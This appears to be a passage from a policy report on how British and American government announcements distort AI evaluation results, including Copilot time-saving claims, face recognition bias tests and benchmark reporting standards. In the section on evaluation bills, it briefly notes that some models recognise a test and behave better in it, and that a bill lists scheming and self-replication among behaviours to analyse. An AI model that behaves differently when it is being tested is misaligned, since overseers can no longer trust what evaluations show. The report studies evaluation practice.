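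The SAFE AI Act also raises a measurement problem that no earlier bill had. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. Inputs such as computing power are easy to count, but the growth rate of capabilities depends on how they are measured, a problem that also affected the British ministers' four-month doubling time. A company could stay within a limit on one benchmark while improving much faster on another. The bound would work only if CAISI fixed the tasks, conditions and unit in advance, and kept some of the tasks private so that developers could not train their models on them.

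Even a mandatory evaluation can end without a result. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. "The model went through mandatory federal evaluation" might then be true of a model that CAISI had not finished evaluating.

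### The case for simple definitions

Drafters have good reasons to base a threshold on training compute, though it is a crude measure, rather than on dangerous capabilities. A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Under a capability threshold, a company would have to run the tests to find out whether the law required it to run them, and it would have an incentive not to test thoroughly.

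Clear numbers are also easier to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that cybersecurity still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on incident reporting. Obernolte defended his bill partly by saying it would give developers "clear rules of the road". Revenue limits exempt universities and small firms from rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

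The usual compromise is to put a simple trigger in the statute and leave the testing methods to a regulator, who can update them. The FRONTIER Act does this for minimum assessment requirements. But legislators then vote on words like "adequate" before anyone has decided what they mean. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act takes a more cautious approach. It proposes a testing programme first, and later a plan for Congress, based on the programme's results, that would recommend standards, certification and licensing. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate lists "scheming behaviors" and self-replication among the things the plan should analyse. This order lets evidence shape the rules, but a programme that takes years could deliver its recommendations long after the models it tested have been replaced. Some models also recognise a test and behave better in it, so a result that showed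 no scheming would still need to be described carefully.

### "Super intelligence"

An executive order of 29 September 2026 further complicated the vocabulary by directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" while leaving the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

15 U.S.C. § 9401 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. The FRONTIER Act adopts the same definition. The definition is very broad and covers both the strongest frontier models and a program that guesses a customer's age from a photograph.

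Outside government, superintelligence usually means an AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. A federal press release could now state that "government scientists tested a Chinese super intelligence model and found that it completed a simulated cyberattack". The wording would comply with the order, and the test could be the one in which Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. Many readers would conclude that the government had confirmed that a superhuman Chinese AI exists. No evaluator measured that, so the sentence would distort what was tested, but the press officer would have had little choice about the term.

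Specialists will adapt quickly, and an agency can prevent most of the confusion by naming the model and explaining the term at first use. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act continued to write "AI" in November and December, so a company may soon read "artificial intelligence" in a statute and "super intelligence" in the guidance that implements it. It would be harder to avoid confusion if an evaluation found a model that outperformed people in every area. The agency would need to tell the public that something had changed, but it would already have used "super intelligence" to describe ordinary software such as spam filters.

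## Which distortions recur, and at what stage do they enter?

The same distortions recur in British and American announcements about frontier models, Copilot and face recognition, and nearly all of them fall into ten types. Simple errors, such as the British release's mistake about how much experience expert cyber tasks require, are separate from these.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
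| A single comparison made general | A result for one pair of systems or one task becomes a claim about a whole class. | The UK's 40-fold "improvement" in safeguards came from two systems. |
| Test conditions dropped | The writer omits a setting or restriction that the result depends on. | A Home Office spokesperson said new face search software had no significant bias, without adding "at some settings". |
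| Baseline changed or left out | Readers cannot tell what the score is compared with. | NIST gave the growth in DeepSeek downloads but not the starting number. |
| An estimate presented as a measurement | Someone's guess appears as if a tester had timed it. | NHS staff's own estimates became a trial finding of 43 minutes a day. |
| A before-and-after difference presented as an effect | The writer credits a change over time to one cause without ruling out others. | No clear case; the 40-fold "improvement" comes closest. |
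| The sample replaced by the number enrolled | The writer counts everyone who had the tool, including those who supplied no data. | Officials averaged 26 minutes over 20,000 civil servants, though only 7,115 had answered. |
| The evaluator renamed or called independent | The text gives the wrong evaluator or none, or doesn't explain whom the evaluator is independent of. | The White House called the DEF CON event an "independent exercise", though the companies volunteered their own models. |
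| A policy conclusion presented as a finding | An official's view of what to do appears as something the test showed. | Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited the DeepSeek tests as showing that foreign AI is dangerous. |
| An unwelcome result left out | The omission changes the meaning of what remains. | The Home Office summarised the police database test without the error rates for Black women. |
| Nothing found presented as nothing there | A test too small or narrow to detect something becomes proof of its absence. | A Metropolitan Police director said face recognition performed "the same across race and gender". |

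The list includes the before-and-after type because it is common elsewhere. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, studied 70 press releases about medical trials that compared a treated group with a control group. In 11 of them, the writers focused on changes within a group instead of the difference between the two. Patients often get better without treatment, so the drug may not have caused such a change. A department could easily make the same mistake by crediting an AI tool with a fall in its backlog.

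The next table shows which types of distortion appear in eight announcements or groups of announcements. "Partly" means that the announcement fits the type only loosely or that officials disclosed the missing fact somewhere less prominent.

| Type | UK AI trends release | Mythos letter | DeepSeek release | NHS Copilot | Civil service Copilot | Live face recognition | Police database | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
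| Single comparison made general | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Conditions dropped | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Baseline changed or left out | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Estimate as measurement | – | – | – | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
| Before-and-after as effect | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sample replaced by enrolment | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
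| Evaluator renamed or "independent" | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |
| Policy conclusion as finding | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Unwelcome result left out | Yes | – | – | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
| Nothing found as nothing there | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |

The table includes only cases with enough public documents to check, so its counts don't show how common each type of distortion is in government announcements generally. The selection could make distortion look more or less common than it is. Accurate announcements of dull results are probably under-represented because they attract little scrutiny. But the table also excludes announcements about unpublished tests, where officials have the most freedom to misdescribe results. The NHS column relies on second-hand accounts of the consultants' report.

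The errors seem to depend on the kind of test. A benchmark gives an exact score on a narrow task, and announcements about frontier models mostly overstated how much the task covered. The Copilot trials tested ordinary office work, so there was no need to exaggerate the task. But the number of minutes saved came from users' guesses, and the press releases obscured this.

### Where the errors entered

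Published documents show roughly where some of these errors began, which was often the executive summary. In their summaries, the UK's AI Security Institute left out that its doubling time was an upper bound, and the Government Digital Service left out that its Copilot savings were self-reported. The Department for Business and Trade and CAISI made similar omissions.

Other errors entered later, such as the warning about foreign AI in Lutnick's quotation. The Home Office published a correct sentence about face recognition in 2023 and made it false two years later by adding the word "age". The error in the NHS figure entered earliest, if participating organisations did nominate success stories for the consultants to use.

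Without the drafts, an outsider can't tell whether a press officer, a policy official or an adviser cut a particular caveat. Researchers in other fields have compared large numbers of papers, press releases and news stories, and these comparisons give better evidence of the stage at which distortions enter.

### Press releases about health research

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal papers behind them and with 668 news stories. For studies that had found only a correlation, they graded how strongly each text claimed a cause. From weakest to strongest, examples are "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" and "drinking wine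 increases cancer risk". They counted a release as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the paper's. They also looked for advice that went beyond the paper's, and for animal studies described as if they were about people.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) replicated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015.

| Kind of exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases exaggerated | News stories exaggerated when the release was | News stories exaggerated when the release was not |
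|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal results applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animal results applied to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

The two sets of results agree closely for causal claims and animal studies. News stories were usually exaggerated when the press release was, and accurate otherwise. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) also covered releases from journals, with broadly similar results.

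The link for advice did not appear in the replication, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice was the reason. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer may sensibly add that people shouldn't eat too much of it, but the coders would have counted that as exaggerated advice. Ministers' policy conclusions raise the same difficulty. A minister is entitled to give advice that goes beyond a test, and that advice is a distortion only if the minister attributes it to the test.

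These studies can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because something in the paper might have led press officers and journalists to exaggerate in the same way. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial, described in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine press offices sent them drafts, and the trial included 312 releases. For some releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a statement on whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. For the control group, they suggested only a trivial synonym. The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

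The randomised comparison found only a small effect. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of news stories when the researchers had tried to correct the release's wording, and in 52 per cent when they had not. For the stories' main claims, the figures were 62 and 60 per cent, and the difference was not significant. But the trial was a weak test, because most press officers were already writing cautiously. Even without the intervention, 82 per cent of main claims in the final releases matched the evidence, compared with 91 per cent with it.

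When Adams and colleagues instead compared the releases as issued, ignoring the random groups, the gap in headlines was much larger, at 60 against 32 per cent, though this is again a correlation. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the wording of a release affects headlines, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The finding about caveats probably matters most for AI announcements, though it too comes from comparing releases as issued. When a release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, 20 per cent of the news stories did too. Journalists almost never added this caveat when the press office had left it out (under 1 per cent of stories).

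The comparisons of releases from 2011 and 2014–15 used the journal paper as their baseline, so they don't count exaggeration in the paper itself. Yavchitz and colleagues checked the conclusions of papers' abstracts for "spin", meaning wording that plays up a treatment's benefits, intentionally or not. When the abstract contained spin, 26 of 28 press releases did too, compared with 7 of 42 when it didn't. Spin was about equally common in releases by press officers (48 per cent) and by other writers (47 per cent). An abstract does much the same job as an executive summary, so the link between spin in abstracts and in releases fits what happened with several of the AI reports. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that 40 per cent of papers based on correlations already made causal claims.

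Newer work suggests the problem persists. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, examined 61 releases about a brain disease associated with repeated head impacts and found that 39 used more causal wording than the paper's abstract. Their method is crude because it counts words such as "increase" and "effect" as causal whatever the sentence means. The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* reports far less speculation in scientific papers than in the press releases and news about them.

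### From universities to governments

Some of this should also apply to governments. Journalists covering an official release face similar time pressure, and Computer Weekly repeated two errors from the British release on AI trends the day it came out. A caveat missing from a ministry's release is probably about as hard to recover as one missing from a university's.

Scientists normally approve university releases about their own work, so Sumner and colleagues hold them mostly responsible for the exaggeration. But an evaluator in a government institute may have no say over a minister's quotation. Political journalists may also be more suspicious of ministers than health reporters are of universities, which would weaken the link between exaggeration in a release and exaggeration in the news.

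Every university release in these studies also had a published paper behind it, whereas readers of government releases often don't know where to find the source. OSR's *Annex C* is an exploratory count of statistical claims in 80 press releases that the UK and devolved governments issued in one week of July 2025. Officials named a source for 36 of the 209 claims (17 per cent) and linked to it for 18.

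The evidence is more direct for research that governments commission. In *Evaluation under contract*, the LSE GV314 Group surveyed 204 academics who had done such work for British departments. About half said officials had asked for substantial changes to their draft, meaning changes to the interpretation or weight of the findings. Most of those asked reached a compromise. One researcher described officials emailing and phoning several times a day to demand the removal of an analysis, which was eventually cut from the executive summary. Yet the researchers who changed their drafts did not produce significantly more favourable reports than those who had not been asked to.

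The choice of questions seems to matter more. When researchers set the questions alone, 23 per cent of their reports supported the policy, compared with 50 per cent when the government set them. In a summary published by LSE (2013), the group said the evidence of government influence was strongest at this design stage. Influence may not explain the whole gap, because departments may write detailed questions for programmes they already have reason to think are working. Still, an accurate press release can describe a test that someone designed to produce a favourable result.

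### Explanations

Lack of space, the most innocent explanation, accounts for many omissions, but it doesn't explain why the British release called its 40-fold figure an "improvement" rather than a "difference". Bratton and colleagues also found that causal overstatement in press releases fell from 28 per cent in early 2014 to 13 per cent in early 2015, after the study of the 2011 releases came out. They can't show that the study caused the fall, and 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. But because the rate halved within a year, such overstatement isn't an unavoidable result of writing briefly.

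Press officers may also fear that caution reduces coverage. It did not in the randomised trial, where 55 per cent of releases made the news with or without the wording intervention. The evidence on exaggeration is less clear. Neither the 2011 study nor its replication found a significant gain in coverage, but exaggerated releases did better in all six comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Bratton and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. A small gain is more plausible than none. Concluding from the non-significant results that there is no gain would repeat the police's mistake about race and gender.

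Political incentives are harder to test. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Government-Sponsored Policy Evaluations* (Vaganay, 2016) examined 13 British evaluations of reforms that had shown no significant benefit on their main measure. All 13 reports used at least one of seven techniques associated with spin, such as stressing results for a subgroup, though that is an easy threshold to meet. Vaganay also found slightly less risk of spin when the reform had a more senior champion, the opposite of what a simple political explanation predicts, but 13 reports are too few to rely on. According to Times Higher Education's *Government funders ‘suppressing health research’* (2021), about one in five public health researchers reported some form of suppression by funders, and government agencies were worse than companies.

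Many errors in AI announcements help the government's case, but politics doesn't explain all of them. The civil service release understated its own annual saving, and NIST understated the American lead in cyber tasks. These two errors seem to come from haste. Incentives can still matter when everyone is honest, because officials are likely to check a disappointing number more carefully than a pleasing one.

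Motives are also easy to misjudge, because a distortion that looks like hype can have another purpose. Researchers and press officers told Bratton and colleagues that university releases described animal studies as if they were about people partly to avoid identifying animal laboratories.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that alarming results bring evaluators attention and also help developers, because a model that could assist hackers must be a capable one. On this view, a model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50 per cent. Leicht adds that when a model does something dangerous under certain conditions, worried readers focus on what it did and sceptics focus on the conditions. This is a good explanation of why announcements leave out conditions, but the essay offers no counts to support it. It also doesn't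 fit the British release on AI trends well, since officials played down a steep rise in self-replication scores as "early signs".

### Distortion before any government is involved

Sometimes the technical source is unclear about what the test measured. A "reasoning" benchmark may measure reasoning, memory of similar questions or skill at multiple choice. Researchers call the match between a test and the concept it is supposed to measure construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks to support the criticism that many lack evidence of construct validity, and concludes that many are "largely useless". That goes too far, because such a benchmark can still show that one model beats another on the same tasks. But an official has to name the ability the model is better at, and will usually take the word from the benchmark or its developer.

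Vague definitions also make errors hard to prove. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that without a precise definition of a concept, it is difficult to tell a failed measurement from a disagreement about what the concept means. An official accused of exaggerating a model's "reasoning" can reply that the critic is using the word differently.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of benchmarks, describes research in which scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A developer could use such a score to present a more capable model as a safer one, and a minister could then repeat the claim and cite a real score in support.

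Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers suggests asking what exactly the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. The guide applies this check to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer about 65 per cent correctly.

A high GPQA score is mostly good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of ability in specialised science generally, because the benchmark leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives little support to claims of general "graduate-level reasoning", which would require evidence from other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and from tests that researchers have already validated. The guide calls these ratings subjective, but its ranking of the three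 claims is hard to dispute.

The British release on AI trends does well on these questions, because officials limited the comparison with PhD-level researchers to tests of scientific knowledge, which is what the institute had measured. The questions don't cover who ran the test, so a reader using them would miss the White House's "independent exercise" and the unnamed evaluator of the NHS trial.

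With GPQA, the exaggeration is in the developers' own announcements. The guide's example is Anthropic's claim that its Claude model has "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". If a minister repeated that phrase, a fact-checker who compared it only with the company's announcement would find no error.

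## What have misdescribed results cost?

The losses that public documents confirm are small, mostly time that journalists, regulators and members of Parliament spent finding out what a figure meant. The largest purchase linked to a misdescribed result, NHS England's Copilot licences for 505,000 staff, probably pays for itself even at the lowest estimate of time saved. Bigger losses are plausible, such as money that could have been better spent elsewhere, but nobody has measured them.

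### The NHS licences

NHS England announced its purchase of Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2026 and justified it with the figure of 43 minutes a day, which reportedly came from nominated success stories. Neither its announcement nor Microsoft's gave a price. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* values the contract at about £120 million, or £238 per user, but doesn't give the contract's length.

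According to Verdict, the list price in 2025 was £277.20 per user per year, so 505,000 licences would cost £140 million a year at full price. The £120 million therefore looks like the price of one year's licences at a modest discount. If it covers three years, each licence costs £79 a year, a discount of over 70 per cent. The calculation here assumes one year because that is the least favourable assumption for the purchase.

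The value of the time saved depends on what staff cost. Verdict valued a year's work by 1,130 civil servants at roughly £50 million, or about £44,000 each. Over 220 working days of 7.5 hours, that comes to £27 an hour. A £238 licence then pays for itself if it saves 8.8 hours a year, or 2.4 minutes per working day.

| Minutes saved per day | Source of the estimate | Value of the time per year | Return on each £1 | Share of saved time that must be useful to break even |
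|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | HMRC trial | £1,190 | £5 | 20% |
| 26 | Cross-government trial | £2,570 | £11 | 9% |
| 43 | NHS announcement | £4,260 | £18 | 6% |

The result holds under harsher assumptions. Many NHS administrators cost less than the average civil servant, and at £15 an hour the break-even point is 4.3 minutes. A gradual rollout raises it further. Microsoft planned to bring in 200,000 users within six months and the rest within a year. If the NHS pays for every licence from the first day while the number of users grows steadily, each full year of use costs about £530. The break-even point is then 5.4 minutes at £27 an hour, or 9.6 minutes at £15, still below 12 minutes.

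The calculation's weak point is its assumption that saved time is worth what the staff member is paid. Saving staff 12 minutes a day doesn't give a hospital more money to spend, and the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that its staff's savings had raised productivity, though it had barely looked for any. It also found that staff were inconsistent in checking Copilot's output, and the calculation leaves out the cost of any mistakes they missed. The Next Web reports that only 3 per cent of Microsoft's 450 million enterprise users pay for Copilot, and more private companies would probably buy it if they were confident that saving three minutes a day covered the price.

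The Next Web reports a much less favourable figure than 12 minutes, an internal estimate it attributes to NHS England that saving 43 minutes a day could free up the equivalent of 3,600 full-time roles for patient care. Across 505,000 users, that saving would equal about 48,000 roles. The smaller number may be a mistake, or it may be based on the assumption that only about 7 per cent of the saved time reaches patients. At £44,000 each, 3,600 roles are worth £159 million, so the purchase would only just pay for itself.

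### Other uses of the money

A purchase can pay for itself and still be worse than another use of the money. Suppose the NHS could have spent the same £120 million on a better appointments system that returned £8 for every £1. Copilot would be the better purchase if it saved 43 minutes a day, but not if it saved 12. If the NHS chose Copilot because of the higher figure and it saved only 12 minutes, the NHS would forgo £360 million in benefits, and its accounts would not show the loss. The appointments system is hypothetical, and no public document compares Copilot with a real alternative.

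Buying fewer licences was a more obvious alternative. NHS England allocates them to hospital trusts by headcount, typically starting at around 2,000 per trust. In the cross-government trial, about 20 per cent of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the same share of NHS users are inactive, their licences cost about £24 million a year. An average taken from success stories leaves out inactive users. An accurate announcement would have given trusts a reason to ask who needed a licence.

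The tax authority, HMRC, may also have had better alternatives. In *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*, Horton (2026) reports that its chief AI officer, James Mitton, credits its established tools with already delivering £8 billion. The return on Copilot licences should be compared with the return on those tools, although the £8 billion needs the same scrutiny as the 43 minutes, and a high past return doesn't mean that the next pound spent on them would earn as much.

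### Would an accurate figure have changed the decision?

We can't know what NHS England would have done if its announcement had been accurate. The closest comparison is HMRC, which bought the same product with a much lower estimate of the time it would save. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reported that HMRC's pilot had projected a saving of two million hours a year. That is about 11 minutes per user per working day if the projection covered the 50,000 licences HMRC planned to have in 2026, or 17 minutes if it covered the 32,000 HMRC planned to start with. The lower figure is close to the 12 minutes from HMRC's randomised trial.

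The roll-out has since shrunk a little. Horton gave the number of licences as 29,000 in April 2026. A month later, *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK* (Wall, 2026) put the initial group at 28,000, still "with a view to" reaching 50,000. At list price, 28,000 licences cost about £7.8 million a year and break even if each user saves 2.8 minutes a day. HMRC also requires 90 minutes of training before staff can use Copilot, which adds less than half a minute a day to the first year's break-even point.

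HMRC seems to have relied at least partly on its own, more modest figure when it bought Microsoft Copilot. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* mentioned the purchase alongside the cross-government trial's saving of "nearly two weeks" a year, so a reader could easily think that HMRC had relied on that trial. HMRC's decision suggests that the NHS might well have bought Copilot even if the announcement had been honest, though perhaps for fewer people or at a lower price.

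The NHS had other reasons to buy Copilot, and its existing ties to Microsoft made the product easy to add whatever a trial found. Microsoft and the government's purchasing agency had signed a five-year agreement that offered Copilot to public bodies from 1 November 2024, two months before the cross-government trial ended and almost a year before the NHS announcement. Microsoft counted more than 70,000 Copilot users in the NHS across England, Scotland and Wales from early trials alone. Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust already had about 1,500 licences by March 2026, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* (2026). The NHS also runs on Microsoft's office software, for which it has a separate five-year contract worth £774 million, as UKAuthority's *NHS England announces new Microsoft licensing deal* reported.

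The announced figure may have persuaded the Treasury, or officials may have added it to a decision they had already made. Only the internal business case could show which, and even that might record the arguments officials thought would succeed instead of the ones that convinced them.

### Bans and police cameras

Representative Darin LaHood used the DeepSeek results to support his bill to keep DeepSeek off US government devices, which is the clearest link between the results and a policy. The bill is older than the results, so they can't have inspired it. Texas and Australia had also barred DeepSeek from government devices by early February 2025.

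Accurate findings would have supported part of such a ban, because the hijacking results are a good reason to keep DeepSeek-based agents away from official email. The bans were mainly about data reaching China through DeepSeek's app, and that concern can justify banning the app even without the evaluation.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's warning about "foreign AI" would support a rule against all Chinese models, but CAISI's measurements don't. Legislators could still argue for a broad rule on other grounds, such as dependence on a rival country or the difficulty of finding a hidden backdoor. If they relied on Lutnick's warning instead, public bodies could lose access to models that are sometimes cheaper, such as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for a reason the tests did not establish.

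In Britain, South Wales Police resumed live face recognition in 2023, when its chief constable overstated what the National Physical Laboratory's test had shown about bias. An accurate account would probably still have supported using the cameras at a high threshold, but it would also have given the Home Office a reason to track the settings forces choose.

False matches from the Police National Database could have done more serious harm, because police may have questioned innocent people as a result. Most of that harm would come from the software and the threshold, not from how officials described the test. The Home Office's vague summary came more than a year after police chiefs restored the lower threshold, so it could have contributed only to harm that came after the summary, by making the problem look less urgent than it was.

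### Evaluators and their critics

There is little sign that evaluators have lost access to models because an announcement misdescribed results. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI about seven months after the press release on DeepSeek. This is weak evidence, because that press release made American companies look good. A Chinese developer would have more reason to refuse to cooperate, but CAISI can download open-weight models without asking.

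Evaluators have lost some freedom to publish, but no public evidence links this to a misdescribed result. The reported pause on CAISI's reports in June 2026 came with an executive order on advanced AI, which is enough to explain the pause.

Damage to credibility is harder to assess. Lutnick's quotation made it much easier to believe Eric Hartford's charge that the DeepSeek evaluation was political. But Hartford also objected to the tests, so he would probably have attacked a neutral press release too. Office Watch worries that "extreme boasts" such as the 43-minute claim make people cynical about AI generally. That is plausible, but no one has surveyed readers of these announcements to test it.

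High expectations can discourage people from using a tool. When the Australian Treasury tried Copilot in 2024, most participants used it two or three times a week or less, and the Treasury (2025) thought unrealistic initial expectations might have contributed. An NHS nurse who has heard that Copilot saves 43 minutes a day may give up on it after a week of saving ten, even though ten minutes a day would easily cover the cost of the licence.

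The work people have done to check figures is better documented. Someone had to file a freedom of information request to learn how consultants arrived at the NHS figure. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has written to ministers more than once about the face recognition results. These efforts probably took days or weeks and cost a tiny fraction of £120 million, but a sentence or two in the original announcements could have saved much of the work.

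A misdescribed result can also discourage further research. The NHS was giving out licences in stages, so it could have chosen at random which staff received them first and compared the two groups for a few months. That would have cost little and produced a much better estimate than any existing trial. Officials who believe that a trial of 30,000 people has settled the question have no reason to run this comparison, which becomes impossible once everyone has a licence. There is no evidence that NHS England considered such a comparison and rejected it.

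### When the announcement understates the result

Errors in the other direction have costs too. Suppose a manager in another department read Civil Service World's overstated headline, "no productivity improvement", and turned down 1,000 licences. If each licence would have saved 12 minutes a day, the department would lose staff time worth about £1.2 million a year to avoid spending £277,000. The loss would attract little attention, because people don't usually file freedom of information requests about software a department didn't buy.

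Understating risks could do more harm. A company that assumed the 40-fold improvement in safeguards announced by the British government applied generally might connect a model to its customer records with too few protections of its own. No public incident has been traced to such a misreading, though a company that made this mistake would be unlikely to disclose it.

Overstating a cyber risk often does less harm than understating it, because the usual response is useful anyway. The British ministers' letter about Claude Mythos Preview, for example, asked businesses to take basic precautions they already needed. If a company installed its security updates a month early because of the letter, it lost very little. A company could lose far more if it put off its updates after reading only that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the best American models, without learning that the model had completed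 one full attack.

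## Which reporting formats and approval procedures keep a result intact?

Nobody has yet shown that a reporting format can keep an AI test result intact from the evaluator's report to a minister's quotation. The best experiments tested something much narrower, and found that readers understand a word like "likely" far better when the same sentence gives the number it stands for. Longer templates and checklists are supported mostly by argument rather than experiments. The arguments are often good, because evaluators who filled in these forms would record the kinds of facts that announcements have left out.

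### Guidance for evaluators

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is a short guide from ISED, the Canadian industry ministry that hosts the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It says evaluators should disclose at least the test's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflict of interest. A conflict-of-interest statement would have helped readers of the NHS Copilot announcement, which did not mention Accenture.

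To explain uncertainty, ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model might score from 74 to 89 per cent on other sets of similar questions, so a rival that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not have given such a range for its 40-fold difference in safeguards, because it published only one timing for each of two systems. If AISI had been required to say so, the figure might have been left out of the press release.

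ISED also asks evaluators to explain whether a score describes a single attempt or repeated attempts. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, someone using it has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on a single attempt and a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

The Canadian guide belongs to a series from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The network's manual, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what anyone can later claim from the score. But the manual does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out red-teaming, uplift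 studies and most of the problems specific to testing AI agents, although many of the results that governments have announced came from such tests.

In its draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, CAISI advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims, and avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark covers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*). Four months before the draft, Commerce Secretary Lutnick generalised in this way when he warned about "foreign AI".

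The draft might not have helped, because NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects to this in the practice headed "Report Qualified Claims". It points out that insurers already use test results to set prices, and asks for advice on explaining results to people who may not understand confidence intervals. The Box Commons promotes safety credentials for AI agents, so it has an interest in wider use of such tests, but it is right that the draft lacks this advice.

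#### Two meanings of a score

A second NIST document, AI 800-3, distinguishes two easily confused meanings of a model's success rate. "Benchmark accuracy" is the rate on the fixed set of tasks in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is the rate on all similar tasks. Suppose a model breaks into 12 of 20 simulated networks. If evaluators ran it a hundred times on each network, they would learn its success rate on those 20 almost exactly, but they would still know little about how it would do on a twenty-first. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because they depend on which tasks happened to be in the test.

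Using 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST's statisticians showed that some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore beat another on a science test without the data establishing that it is better at science.

Lutnick needed to make this distinction when he claimed that "American AI dominates." A 1.2-point lead on one knowledge benchmark may be real for those questions, but it is very little evidence of a lead in general knowledge.

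The statisticians also recommend a method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. It gives narrower margins for generalized accuracy but relies on more assumptions, which evaluators need to disclose. It can also reveal differences that don't show in an average. On two sets of reasoning tasks, the models averaged about 83 per cent, but on one set they were more consistent when asked the same question repeatedly. This matters to a buyer because a tool that fails on the same questions every time is easier to work around than one that fails unpredictably.

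### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed standard, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

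One criterion covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluators decided this before running the test. In the standard's invented example, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill, while a higher score is only a reason for more tests. An official who had read that sentence would find it hard to announce simply that a model had "passed".

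Other criteria concern the number of people who provided the human baseline, their qualifications and their scores. AISI published no such baseline with its finding about novices in the laboratory, so readers could not check the government's claim that the work was previously "out of reach". The first version of STREAM doesn't formally cover studies of that kind, though McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to apply to them.

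In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, applied it to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before the standard came out. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one company for at least one test, and another 8 were partly met. No company met the other 7. None gave an example question, for instance, or stated what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so the average report was probably worse.

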